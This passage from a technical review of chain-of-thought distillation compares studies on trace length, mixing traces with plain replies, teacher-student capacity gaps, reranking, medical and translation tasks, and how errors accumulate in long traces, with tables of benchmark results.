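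$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta\,\big(1 - e^{-\gamma x^{\delta}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the compute used at test time, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with no compute, and $\alpha + \beta$ is a ceiling that cannot exceed the teacher's accuracy. The other two parameters set how quickly accuracy approaches the ceiling. A curve with four adjustable parameters can fit five student sizes closely whether or not it predicts a sixth, and Boizard and colleagues say that only experiments with larger students could confirm the trend.

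Much of the compute went into wrong answers, whose traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those of correct ones. To save compute, Boizard and colleagues tried stopping the student once its trace passed a set length. They tested several cut-offs, but accuracy fell along with compute, and the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of compute did not change. Doubling the limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens even raised scores on some mathematical benchmarks, so some long traces were evidently being cut off before they reached a correct answer.

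### Mixing traces with plain replies

Using traces for only some of the questions takes less compute. Boizard and colleagues varied the share of questions with traces from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. They trained some students on the plain replies first and the traces afterwards, and others on a mix of the two from the start.

When plain replies came first in training, accuracy stopped improving once traces made up 25% of the data for general multiple choice and 75% for mathematical multiple choice. On open-ended tasks, accuracy kept rising up to 100%, but 25–50% traces gave most of the gain. Using fewer traces also reduces the amount of training text. If traces are ten times as long as plain replies, a dataset with 25% traces has $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 3.25$ units of text, compared with 10 for traces alone.

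Training on plain replies first saved compute but did not make the final student more accurate than training on traces alone. The one exception was the 0.5B student on general multiple choice, which did best with no traces.

Mixing traces and plain replies from the start gave less predictable results. With 25–50% traces, students beat plain-reply training in mathematics and still wrote concise answers. Once traces made up more than half of the data, the students switched abruptly to writing long traces. Accuracy also varied erratically with the share of traces, most of all on general open-ended tasks.

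Boizard and colleagues also trained students on general questions first and mathematics second. Students of 1.5B and above got their best mathematical results when both stages used traces, and those above 3B also kept their general reasoning ability. The 0.5B student got worse overall. Using traces for the general questions and plain replies for the mathematics did no better than using plain replies in both stages, and often did worse for the smaller students.

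All these figures come from Qwen teachers and students. Boizard and colleagues extended the study to a second teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and to Gemma 3 students of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, using 200,000 general questions. They present those results only as charts.

### Ranking search results

Search provides a stricter test, on a task whose final answer is a single word. A search system usually fetches candidate passages with a method that needs little compute, then a second model, the reranker, sorts them. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models as rerankers on about 386,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. One version of each model learned to judge a passage "true" (relevant) or "false" immediately. The other learned to write a trace first, using examples from the reasoning model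 DeepSeek-R1. Both versions learned from the same labels, so the final answers in their training data matched exactly.

The table shows NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. BRIGHT is a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, and none of the student models trained on it.

| Test and student | Trained without traces | Trained with traces | Trained with traces, reasoning blocked at test time |
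|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO, 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| BRIGHT, 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

Training without traces gave the better average at every size, even on BRIGHT. The BRIGHT passages scored 27.0 in their original order, and reordering them with the 1.5B and 3B students lowered that score whether or not the students had trained on traces.

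For the last column, Jedidi and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the student had finished thinking, which forced it to answer without writing a trace. On BRIGHT, skipping the trace recovered nearly all of the 7B student's loss, so most of the harm there came from writing the trace at test time. On MS MARCO, it recovered only 1.4 of the 5 points lost, which suggests that training on traces had also made the student's direct judgments worse.

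Jedidi and colleagues trace part of the problem to how a reranker scores passages. If $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the raw scores that the student gives to the two possible answers, the relevance score is

$$R = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}.$$

If a trace ends with the conclusion that a passage is relevant, the student is almost certain to answer "true", so the score $R$ is close to 1. Two passages judged relevant therefore get nearly the same score, even if one is much more useful. On one MS MARCO test set, the 7B student trained without traces gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The student trained with traces gave almost none a score in that range, but blocking its reasoning raised the share to 21.4%.

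Blocking the reasoning generally made the 7B student worse at deciding whether a passage was relevant, but better at ranking. Polarised scores cannot be the full explanation, because the 7B student trained without traces was also the better yes-or-no classifier, with a higher F1 on all five MS MARCO test sets. Similarly polarised scores may have affected Su and colleagues' dementia experiment, since ROC-AUC also depends on ordering cases by risk.

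Model size had a different effect here than Boizard and colleagues found. On BRIGHT's Stack Overflow questions, traces raised the scores of the 1.5B and 3B students by 5.3 and 7.4 points but lowered the 7B student's score by 4.3. Traces helped all three sizes on AoPS, a set of competition mathematics problems, although every score was below 6.

### Medical questions

In medicine, the effect of reasoning traces depended on the dataset. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three published collections of medical questions, with and without their traces. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. A classifier that agreed with expert labels 81% of the time sorted the test questions by whether they mainly need reasoning or knowledge.

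| Training set | All questions | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical-o1 | 50.7 → 51.9 | 41.7 → 42.1 | 55.1 → 56.6 |
| MedReason | 51.6 → 50.4 | 44.4 → 41.2 | 55.1 → 54.9 |
| m23k | 47.8 → 56.1 | 38.3 → 47.1 | 52.5 → 60.5 |

Each cell shows accuracy in percent, first for answer-only fine-tuning and then for training with traces. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 44.4% overall when it answered directly and 51.6% when prompted to reason. Only training on the m23k traces raised its accuracy clearly above that prompted score.

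The m23k traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and were much longer than the others, which came from GPT-4o. Thapa and colleagues think the longer chains probably explain the gain, but the three collections also contain different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the teacher or the length. Part of the 8.3-point gain comes from a weak baseline, because answer-only training did worse on m23k than on the other two sets. The gain over the best answer-only student is 4.5 points.

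The m23k traces raised scores by 8.0 points on knowledge questions and 8.8 points on reasoning questions. If traces mainly taught the student to reason through a case, the gap should be wider. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps models recall facts, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same split between datasets as Llama. It did better without the medical-o1 and MedReason traces, while the m23k traces raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 36.8% to 41.3%. MedReason's traces could still be useful in a prompt. Llama scored 52.8% without fine-tuning when its prompt included the two most similar MedReason examples and their traces, compared with 50.4% after fine-tuning on all the MedReason examples.

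### Translation and conversation ratings

Open-ended tasks do not always gain from reasoning traces. In *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025) found that translation did not gain when the traces were ordinary explanations. They trained a student model, the 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, to translate English into Xhosa. The teacher saw each sentence with its translation and explained how a translator might get from one to the other, so the traces were answer-conditioned. With all six styles of explanation they tried, the student did worse than when it trained on plain sentence pairs.

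A different kind of trace did help. Zebaze and colleagues had the teacher translate each sentence through a series of separate prompts, for example by writing a draft, listing its errors and revising it, and then joined the outputs into one text. Training on these traces beat training on plain translation pairs by up to 3.5 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The gain came mainly from the draft translations. Unlike a remark about word order, a draft gives the student partial work to improve, much as a subtotal does in arithmetic.

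Even so, the teacher was more useful when it improved the target translations or wrote additional sentence pairs. With either approach, the student can still answer directly, so each translation takes no extra compute. This result agrees with the compute comparisons by Boizard and colleagues, although it comes from one small student and one language pair.

Tasks with short, fixed answers can also gain, as conversation rating did in Shah and colleagues' experiments. On 500 conversations that two human experts had rated identically, explanations reduced the students' error in naturalness ratings for all six training datasets. For the student trained on Amazon product questions, the mean squared error fell from 0.0254 to 0.0157. These results suggest that the students learned more than how to imitate the language models that produced the other ratings.

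Cutting the explanations to their first 25–50 words gave about the same benefit as keeping the full text, probably because they tended to open with an overall verdict. The benefit was less consistent across datasets than Shah and colleagues report. They mention one case where explanations worsened naturalness predictions on an unfamiliar dataset, but their table contains three.

### Forecasting research results

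The largest apparent loss from traces comes from an unequal comparison. Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 77.1% after training on labels alone, 37.5% after training on explanations taken from research papers, and 25.5% after training on traces from GPT-5.

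The label-only student trained on 10,619 pairs. The paper explanations covered only 170 pairs, and the GPT-5 traces made up 2,738 examples, counting each pair in both orders. The gap of 40 to 50 points is therefore weak evidence about the traces. Strikingly, though, training on 2,738 traces that all ended in the correct answer left the student's score roughly where it was before training, at 25.3% with its reasoning mode on.

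Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, which rewarded correct predictions, closed most of the gap. Accuracy rose to 71.4% for the student first trained on the paper explanations and 68.9% for the one first trained on GPT-5's traces. A student given reinforcement learning without first training on traces reached 72.7%.

The best student trained by reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that another team had collected, compared with 63.4% for the label-only student. Better reasoning may not explain the difference, because the reinforcement-learning student's traces shrank during training to superficial justifications, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

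## Small students and strong teachers

Qwen3-8B may have learned so little from GPT-5's traces because GPT-5 was too strong a teacher for it. A student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one, a finding usually called the "capacity gap." Researchers first reported it in an older form of distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that the older analyses do not carry over directly to CoT distillation, because the student sees only sampled text.

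Whether a stronger teacher helps can also depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter student learned more in pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited from a more capable teacher, Mistral Medium 3.1.

If the gap is common in CoT distillation, practitioners have to train a student on each candidate teacher's traces and compare the results, rather than simply pick the strongest teacher.

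### Evidence that small students need simpler traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten instruct models on solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They tested the students on MATH, GSM8K and three sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench).

Li, Yue and colleagues compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, with short traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In another experiment, they compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each experiment they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which left 5,383 for trace length and 4,539 for teacher size.

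| Qwen2.5 student | Average score with long traces minus score with short traces |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 |
| 3B | −3.1 |
| 7B | +1.7 |
| 32B | +13.7 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger students with long ones. Teacher size had a similar but weaker effect, and the smallest students tended to learn more from the small teacher.

The student's prior training also affected the gap, so parameter count is only part of the explanation. The gap was smaller for students specialised in mathematics than for general ones, and larger for base models than for instruct models.

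Some of these differences are weakly supported, because Li, Yue and colleagues ran each configuration only once and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If the five benchmarks count equally, one more correct AIME answer adds about 0.7 points to the average, so two or three such answers could account for the 7B student's advantage.

The 13.7-point difference at 32B has a simpler explanation than capacity. The 32B student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also generated the short traces, so it had little to learn from training on them. The training method also differed by size, with LoRA for the 14B and 32B students and full-parameter training for the smaller ones.

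Later work found the same ordering at smaller sizes. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students and tested them on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Short traces worked better at 1.5B and 3B, and long traces worked slightly better at 7B.

Lan and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, which determine how training changes the student's parameters. They measured a gradient's size by its nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the gradient matrix. Long traces produced larger gradients than short ones at all three student sizes, and the difference was greater for larger students. In the attention layers, it was 0.04 to 0.42 for the 1.5B student and 0.65 to 1.63 for the 7B student. For students of 3B and larger, long traces also tended to concentrate the gradients in fewer directions.

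They take this as a sign that larger students can turn long traces into strong, coherent updates. But a large gradient shows only that training strongly affects the parameters, not that the student improves.

### Blending easy and hard traces

A blend of long and short traces might work better than either alone if long traces are too hard for a small student and short ones carry too little information. Li, Yue and colleagues proposed Mix Distillation, which combines four parts easier traces, either short ones or those from a small teacher, with one part harder traces. They reported that small students did better on the mixture than on either source alone.

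Lan and colleagues blended the teachers instead of the data. They averaged the parameters of a reasoning model, $\Theta_{\text{reason}}$, and an instruct model, $\Theta_{\text{instruct}}$:

$$\Theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\Theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_{\text{reason}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Raising $\lambda$ shifts the blended teacher smoothly from long traces towards short ones. With blended 32B teachers, two 3B students (one Qwen, one Llama) typically did best at an intermediate $\lambda$. Both models used in the blend belong to the Qwen2.5-32B family, so differences in their background knowledge probably explain little of this result.

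### Comparing the students with their untrained selves

Li, Yue and colleagues did not compare their distilled students with the same models before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that baseline. They reused the published data and training settings for six Qwen2.5 instruct students, from 0.5B to 32B, and gave every model the same test prompt. In most configurations, the student scored lower after distillation than it had before.

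The original study had therefore largely compared how much different kinds of training harmed small students. A small student trained on short traces did better than one trained on long traces, but in most cases it would have done better still without the training.

Li, Yue and colleagues showed that small instruct students score lower after training on long traces than on short traces for the same problems. This helps someone choosing between the two, but it is weaker evidence about what small students can learn, because long traces may simply have disturbed existing skills more. Kajitsuka and colleagues' result is also limited, because they tested only instruct models on mathematics, and a base model usually has more to gain from training on solutions.

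*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still repeated the original reading of the finding, that small students learn better from short solutions, alongside Luo and colleagues' report that even a small amount of long data harms them.

The missing baseline also made Mix Distillation look better than it was. The number of times training updates the parameters is

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{passes through the data}}{\text{batch size} \times \text{accumulation steps}},$$

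where accumulation steps are the batches that training combines into one update. Every student made two passes through the data. Ordinary distillation used a batch size of 2 and one accumulation step, which gives $N$ updates for $N$ examples. Mix Distillation used a batch size of 5 and four accumulation steps, which gives $N/10$. Kajitsuka and colleagues think Li, Yue and colleagues chose the larger batches so that each update would include traces from both teachers.

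If training harms a student, a method that makes a tenth as many updates will probably harm it less, whatever the data. To test this, Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using ordinary distillation with the larger effective batch. On MATH-500, training on the large teacher's traces alone now matched or beat training on the mixture. Students that received fewer updates also consistently lost less accuracy.

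This accounts for much of Mix Distillation's apparent advantage, at least for that student. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not repeat the test on the mixture of long and short traces, or on students with 3B parameters or fewer, for which Li, Yue and colleagues had recommended the method.

### Tasks on which distillation helps

To compare teachers fairly, Kajitsuka and colleagues needed tasks on which distillation improves the student. They chose BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of tasks that includes completing bracket sequences, tracking swapped objects and sorting words. In earlier work, many solved examples in the prompt had improved recent models' performance on BBH but not on mathematics. Kajitsuka and colleagues reasoned that BBH examples contain patterns that a student does not already know.

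They also dropped the rule that both teachers must solve a problem. That rule isolates the quality of the traces, but it removes the stronger teacher's advantage of solving more problems and harder ones. Someone building a model would use every correct trace. They also kept every student smaller than its teacher, since distillation is usually meant to produce a cheaper model. In the original experiments, some students were larger than their 3B teacher.

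The new experiments used 15 BBH tasks and students of 0.5B to 7B. Most tasks had 150 training questions and 100 test questions. One comparison used Qwen2.5 teachers of 14B and 72B, and the other used the same 32B teachers of short and long traces as before. Averaging the published scores over the 15 tasks gives these accuracies in percent:

| Student | Untrained | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
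|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The untrained students' scores cover the training and test questions together, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, distillation clearly helped, raising scores by 11 to 35 points on average. Distilled students consistently beat untrained ones on 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of trace lengths.

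Some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning. On Temporal Sequences, a task with four answer options, the untrained 1.5B student scored 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, and distillation may have taught it the expected format. Answer-only fine-tuning might have done the same, but Kajitsuka and colleagues did not include that comparison, so the full gain cannot be attributed to the rationales.

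Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed with larger students. Eight of the 11 successful tasks fitted this pattern when the teachers differed in size, but only two of the 10 did when the teachers differed in trace length.

On average, the larger teacher seems to be a problem mainly for the smallest student. The 0.5B student scored 4.4 points higher with the 14B teacher than with the 72B teacher, while the other three students scored about two points higher with the 72B teacher. Contrary to the result in mathematics, long traces had their largest average advantage with the 0.5B student.

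That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the long traces on BBH do not appear to have been very long. Students trained on them averaged 339 to 449 tokens per question, with up to 4,000 available, compared with 235 to 299 for students trained on short traces.

A tight limit on output length could still make short traces preferable. With a 512-token limit, the 7B student scored 81.0% with short traces and 78.7% with long ones. The 0.5B student did better with long traces at every limit tested.

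### Why the stronger teacher sometimes won clearly

The stronger teacher had its clearest advantage on tasks where the two teachers' scores were far apart. On Dyck Languages, the bracket task, the 14B teacher scored 31.6% and the 72B teacher 61.2%. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained the students three times on this task, and the 1.5B student averaged 13.0% with the 14B teacher's traces and 49.7% with the 72B teacher's.

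The ordinary model was sometimes a stronger teacher than the reasoning model. On the same task, the ordinary 32B teacher scored 58.8%, while QwQ, the reasoning model, scored 40.4%. The ordinary teacher's students also did better at every size tested, by about 20 points at 1.5B and 3B.

Most of this advantage seems to come from having more correct traces. The 14B teacher provided 49 training examples for Dyck Languages and the 72B teacher provided 90. When Kajitsuka and colleagues again kept only the examples that both teachers got right, each teacher had 44, and the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. On Word Sorting, where the larger teacher had supplied a third more examples, the difference fell from 5.0 points to 1.75.

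They conclude that quantity mattered more than quality. However, the rule removes the examples that the weaker teacher got wrong, which are probably harder and may teach more. Training on a random 44 of the larger teacher's 90 examples would separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their difficulty.

Both findings can be true because the studies compared teachers differently. Li, Yue and colleagues used the same problems for every teacher and found that a stronger teacher's traces can be worse for a small student. Kajitsuka and colleagues included the extra correct traces that the stronger teacher produced and found that these can outweigh the disadvantage.

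How often the capacity gap appears is less certain. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated their runs on only four tasks, none of which had shown a clear gap the first time. The repeats confirm that the gap can be absent, but the eight tasks where teacher size did produce a gap were run only once. With Gemma 2 teachers of 9B and 27B, the gap appeared on one of five tasks.

### Screening tasks before training

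Kajitsuka and colleagues chose their 15 tasks with a rule that needs no fine-tuning. They gave every teacher and every untrained student a few solved examples in the prompt, averaged the scores within each group, and kept a task if

$$\text{average teacher score} - \text{average student score} > 30 \text{ points}.$$

A large difference suggests that the teachers have knowledge the students lack. On the mathematics benchmarks, where distillation mostly hurt performance, the difference was never above 30. With the Gemma teachers, five BBH tasks passed, and distillation helped on all five.

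The evidence just below the threshold is mixed. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested three of the six tasks with differences between 20 and 30 points, and distillation was not reliable on any of them. Two of the three had almost identical differences, 28.8 points for Multistep Arithmetic and 28.9 for Object Counting, but very different results:

| Task and student | Untrained | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
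|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep Arithmetic, 0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 | 62 | 83 |
| Multistep Arithmetic, 7B | 95 | 73 | 88 | 96 | 82 |
| Object Counting, 0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 | 43 | 26 |
| Object Counting, 7B | 82 | 55 | 56 | 53 | 40 |

Training on the 72B teacher's traces more than tripled the 0.5B student's accuracy on arithmetic, the opposite of the effect expected from a capacity gap. On counting, training on teacher traces cut the 7B student's accuracy from 82% to between 40% and 56%. Poor teachers cannot explain the loss, since all four scored about 90% or more on counting and every training trace reached the correct answer.

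Part of the problem is that the rule averages over students. On arithmetic, the untrained 0.5B student was 67 points behind the teachers and the 7B student only 3, so applying the rule to each student separately would have predicted which ones gained. This would not have worked for counting, where the 0.5B student was 39 points behind the teachers but still lost accuracy with three of the four.

A larger difference does not guarantee success either. Distillation was reliable on six of the eight tasks that meet a higher threshold of 40 points. The two exceptions, which involve determining the order of five or seven objects, had differences of about 48 points.

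These judgments are also noisy. With 100 test questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points, and a single student falling short could disqualify a task. On Penguins in a Table, which has only about 60 test questions, one 0.5B configuration had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across three runs. Kajitsuka and colleagues present the threshold as a rule of thumb and advise comparing every distilled student with the same model before distillation.

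### How much detail a student can use

Traces can also differ in how much they explain. In *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write each solution at six levels of detail, from the bare steps to a full explanation. They trained seven students on mathematics and commonsense questions. Four were from the older BLOOM family, and the others were Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The teachers saw the correct answers, so the traces were answer-conditioned.

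| Test and student | Answer only | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, BLOOM 3B | 4.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| CommonSenseQA, BLOOM 3B | 20.6 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| CommonSenseQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.0 | 72.6 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

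On CommonSenseQA, more detail hurt the weaker students more. All four BLOOM models did best at level 1 or 2 and scored 6 to 8 points lower at level 6, while the newer models scored about 3 points below their best at that level. The GSM8K results are less clear, since both 3B students did best at the middle levels and most differences were small. Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger students benefit from finer detail, but this table supports that only to a limited extent.

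They also tested whether detail helps only because it makes a trace longer, by repeating the text of Gemma 2B's level 1 traces until they were as long as level 5 traces. Accuracy on GSM8K was 47.6% without padding, 46.6% with it and 52.9% with real level 5 traces. The gain therefore came from the added explanation, although the test does not show why even more detail sometimes hurt.

The students' model family mattered more than their size. Averaged over the six levels, Llama 3.2 3B scored 61.4% on GSM8K and BLOOM 3B only 22.2%. Llama 3.2 1B, with a third of the parameters, reached 38.9%. Weak pretraining may often explain poor results that seem to be due to small size.

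Unlike the studies of trace length, this one also fine-tuned students on answers alone. With GPT-4o's traces, students scored below their answer-only versions in 11 of 49 combinations of student and dataset, and ten of those involved BLOOM models. On MATH, all four BLOOM models did worse with traces, though every score was below 5%. The other case was Gemma 2B on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy was 69.9% with answers alone and 67.2% with traces, in line with earlier losses on that test.

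The largest gains on CommonSenseQA are unreliable because four of the seven answer-only students scored at about chance level. BLOOM 1.1B reached 41.7% with answer-only training, so the weaker scores probably reflect failed runs. The comparison has no untrained student, although Chen, Sun and colleagues describe it as before and after distillation. Their claim that stronger students gain more from distillation is therefore about the gain over answer-only training.

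They also found that rewriting traces in another format usually helped little and sometimes did considerable harm. On OpenBookQA, turning the explanations into logical symbols lowered every student's score by between 5 and 14 points. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that format has a minimal effect on small students.

Human solutions were nearly always correct, but student models learned mathematics better from the language models' traces. Many human solutions were terse, sometimes only an equation. On StrategyQA, the human traces worked better, as they had in Magister and colleagues' experiment. The human traces often supplied the facts needed for an answer, such as how many children Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar had.

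### Choosing among eleven teachers

*In Good GRACEs* (2025) argues, from experiments on mathematics, that choosing a teacher means considering the teacher and the student together. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had 11 teacher reasoning models solve 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five base students on each teacher's long traces, and repeated every pairing three times with fresh traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for seven of the teachers and three of the students.

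| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |
| Magistral-Small, 24B | 71.0 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 68.8 |

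Some pairs of teachers fit the pattern a capacity gap predicts. Qwen3-8B was 4.6 points better than DeepSeek-R1 for the 3B student, while DeepSeek-R1 was 2.5 points better for the 14B student. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the smallest teacher, did well with all three students, so a teacher's size is a poor guide to how suitable its traces are.

The results also show that the higher-scoring teacher is not always the better choice. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend choosing the higher-scoring teacher when the candidates differ substantially and distillation is known to help. GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small, about the same difference as between the 14B and 72B teachers on Word Sorting, but Magistral-Small produced the better student in all five cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 22.8% when trained on Magistral-Small's traces and 15.2% when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's.

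Yang and colleagues do not report the students' scores before training, so their table ranks the teachers but doesn't show how much each one helped. They found no simple rule based on size or model family, but they suspect GPT-OSS did badly because its way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the students.

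## Long traces, accumulated errors and the amount of training data

Li, Yue and colleagues trained their students on only about 5,000 long traces, so the small students might simply have needed more. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with up to 220,000 traces and compared each student's scores before and after training.

### From 8,000 traces to 220,000

The students were nine instruct models: five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, three Llama models from 1B to 8B, and Gemma 3 1B. Luo and colleagues took one correct DeepSeek-R1 trace for each mathematics problem, dropped the few longer than 16,384 tokens, and built six training sets of increasing size. They averaged each student's accuracy over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

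After training on 8,000 traces, accuracy fell in all three model families. Gemma 3 1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 50% to 45%.

With more traces, scores rose again, and larger students recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to slightly exceed its original score. The two weakest students never returned to their original scores. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before training, and Gemma scored 15%.

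The training settings changed along with the data, so we can't conclude from these results that small students need more data. The last column below is derived from the other three.

| Traces | Passes through the data | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 16 | 4,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 64 | 3,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 3,000 |
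| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | about 3,400 |

Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students lost less when training made fewer updates. Fewer updates can't explain the recovery here, because the number of updates hardly changed. But the batch size grew sixteenfold while the learning rate stayed the same. An update averaged over 128 traces is much less noisy than one averaged over eight, so larger batches might have produced some of the recovery without any new data. Drawing batches of eight from the full collection for 4,000 updates would help to separate the effect of batch size from that of new data, but Luo and colleagues did not run that test.

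They also did not train any student on short solutions to the same problems. Their results show that training on a modest number of DeepSeek-R1 traces harms instruct models, but not how much of the harm comes from the traces' length.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which might repair the damage. Luo and colleagues gave the three smallest Qwen students about 8,000 further problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Students that had first trained on 8,000 traces were still less accurate and wrote longer answers than students that had skipped distillation.

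Students that had first trained on 128,000 traces improved faster and finished higher than both. Even the 0.5B student did so, although it had started reinforcement learning below its original score. It ended 13% above the baseline and more than 60% above its own score before reinforcement learning (both percentages are evidently relative). A student's accuracy immediately after distillation can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy after further training.

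Part of that improvement may have come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. Answers in this stage were limited to 8,192 tokens, half the limit used in testing, and an answer cut off before its conclusion could not earn a reward. The distilled students' answers did become much shorter early in the training.

### Copying the form of reflection

To find out why the students got worse, Luo and colleagues searched their MATH-500 answers for reflection, passages where a student rechecks a step or reconsiders its approach. They identified reflection using a list of phrases such as "double-check" and judgments from GPT-4o-mini. In the Qwen students, the share of answers with reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. Reflective answers from the 1.5B and 3B students were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest, although harder problems probably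 lead to both reflection and longer answers.

The students had evidently learned to check before they could check well. This is clearer in a second test of 400 arithmetic expressions, which have 5 to 15 operations each and take no mathematical insight to solve. After 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Most of the other students followed the same pattern and recovered with more data. The exceptions were the two smallest Llama models, which had started below 20% accuracy.

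One of these expressions simplifies to 11,250 + 59 + 71 + 60, which is 11,440. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly before it was trained on any traces. After training on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290. It rechecked the sum several times and repeated the mistake each time, then added the numbers in another order and made a different mistake. After more than 5,000 tokens, it answered 11,430. The same model trained on 64,000 traces also rechecked its work repeatedly, but its checks were correct and it reached the right answer.

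Luo and colleagues conclude that mistakes have more chances to accumulate in longer answers. The arithmetic test is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because training changed the student as well as the length of its answers. The student did not make this mistake before training, so training may also have made it less reliable at each step.

### How errors add up

The simplest model of accumulating errors assumes that every step must be right and that each step is right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before. A solution of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

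$$p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$, a 30-step solution succeeds 74% of the time and a 200-step solution only 13% of the time.

Long traces also contain checks, which can catch mistakes. If the student repairs a share $\rho$ of its errors, the probability of success becomes

$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\rho)\big)^n.$$

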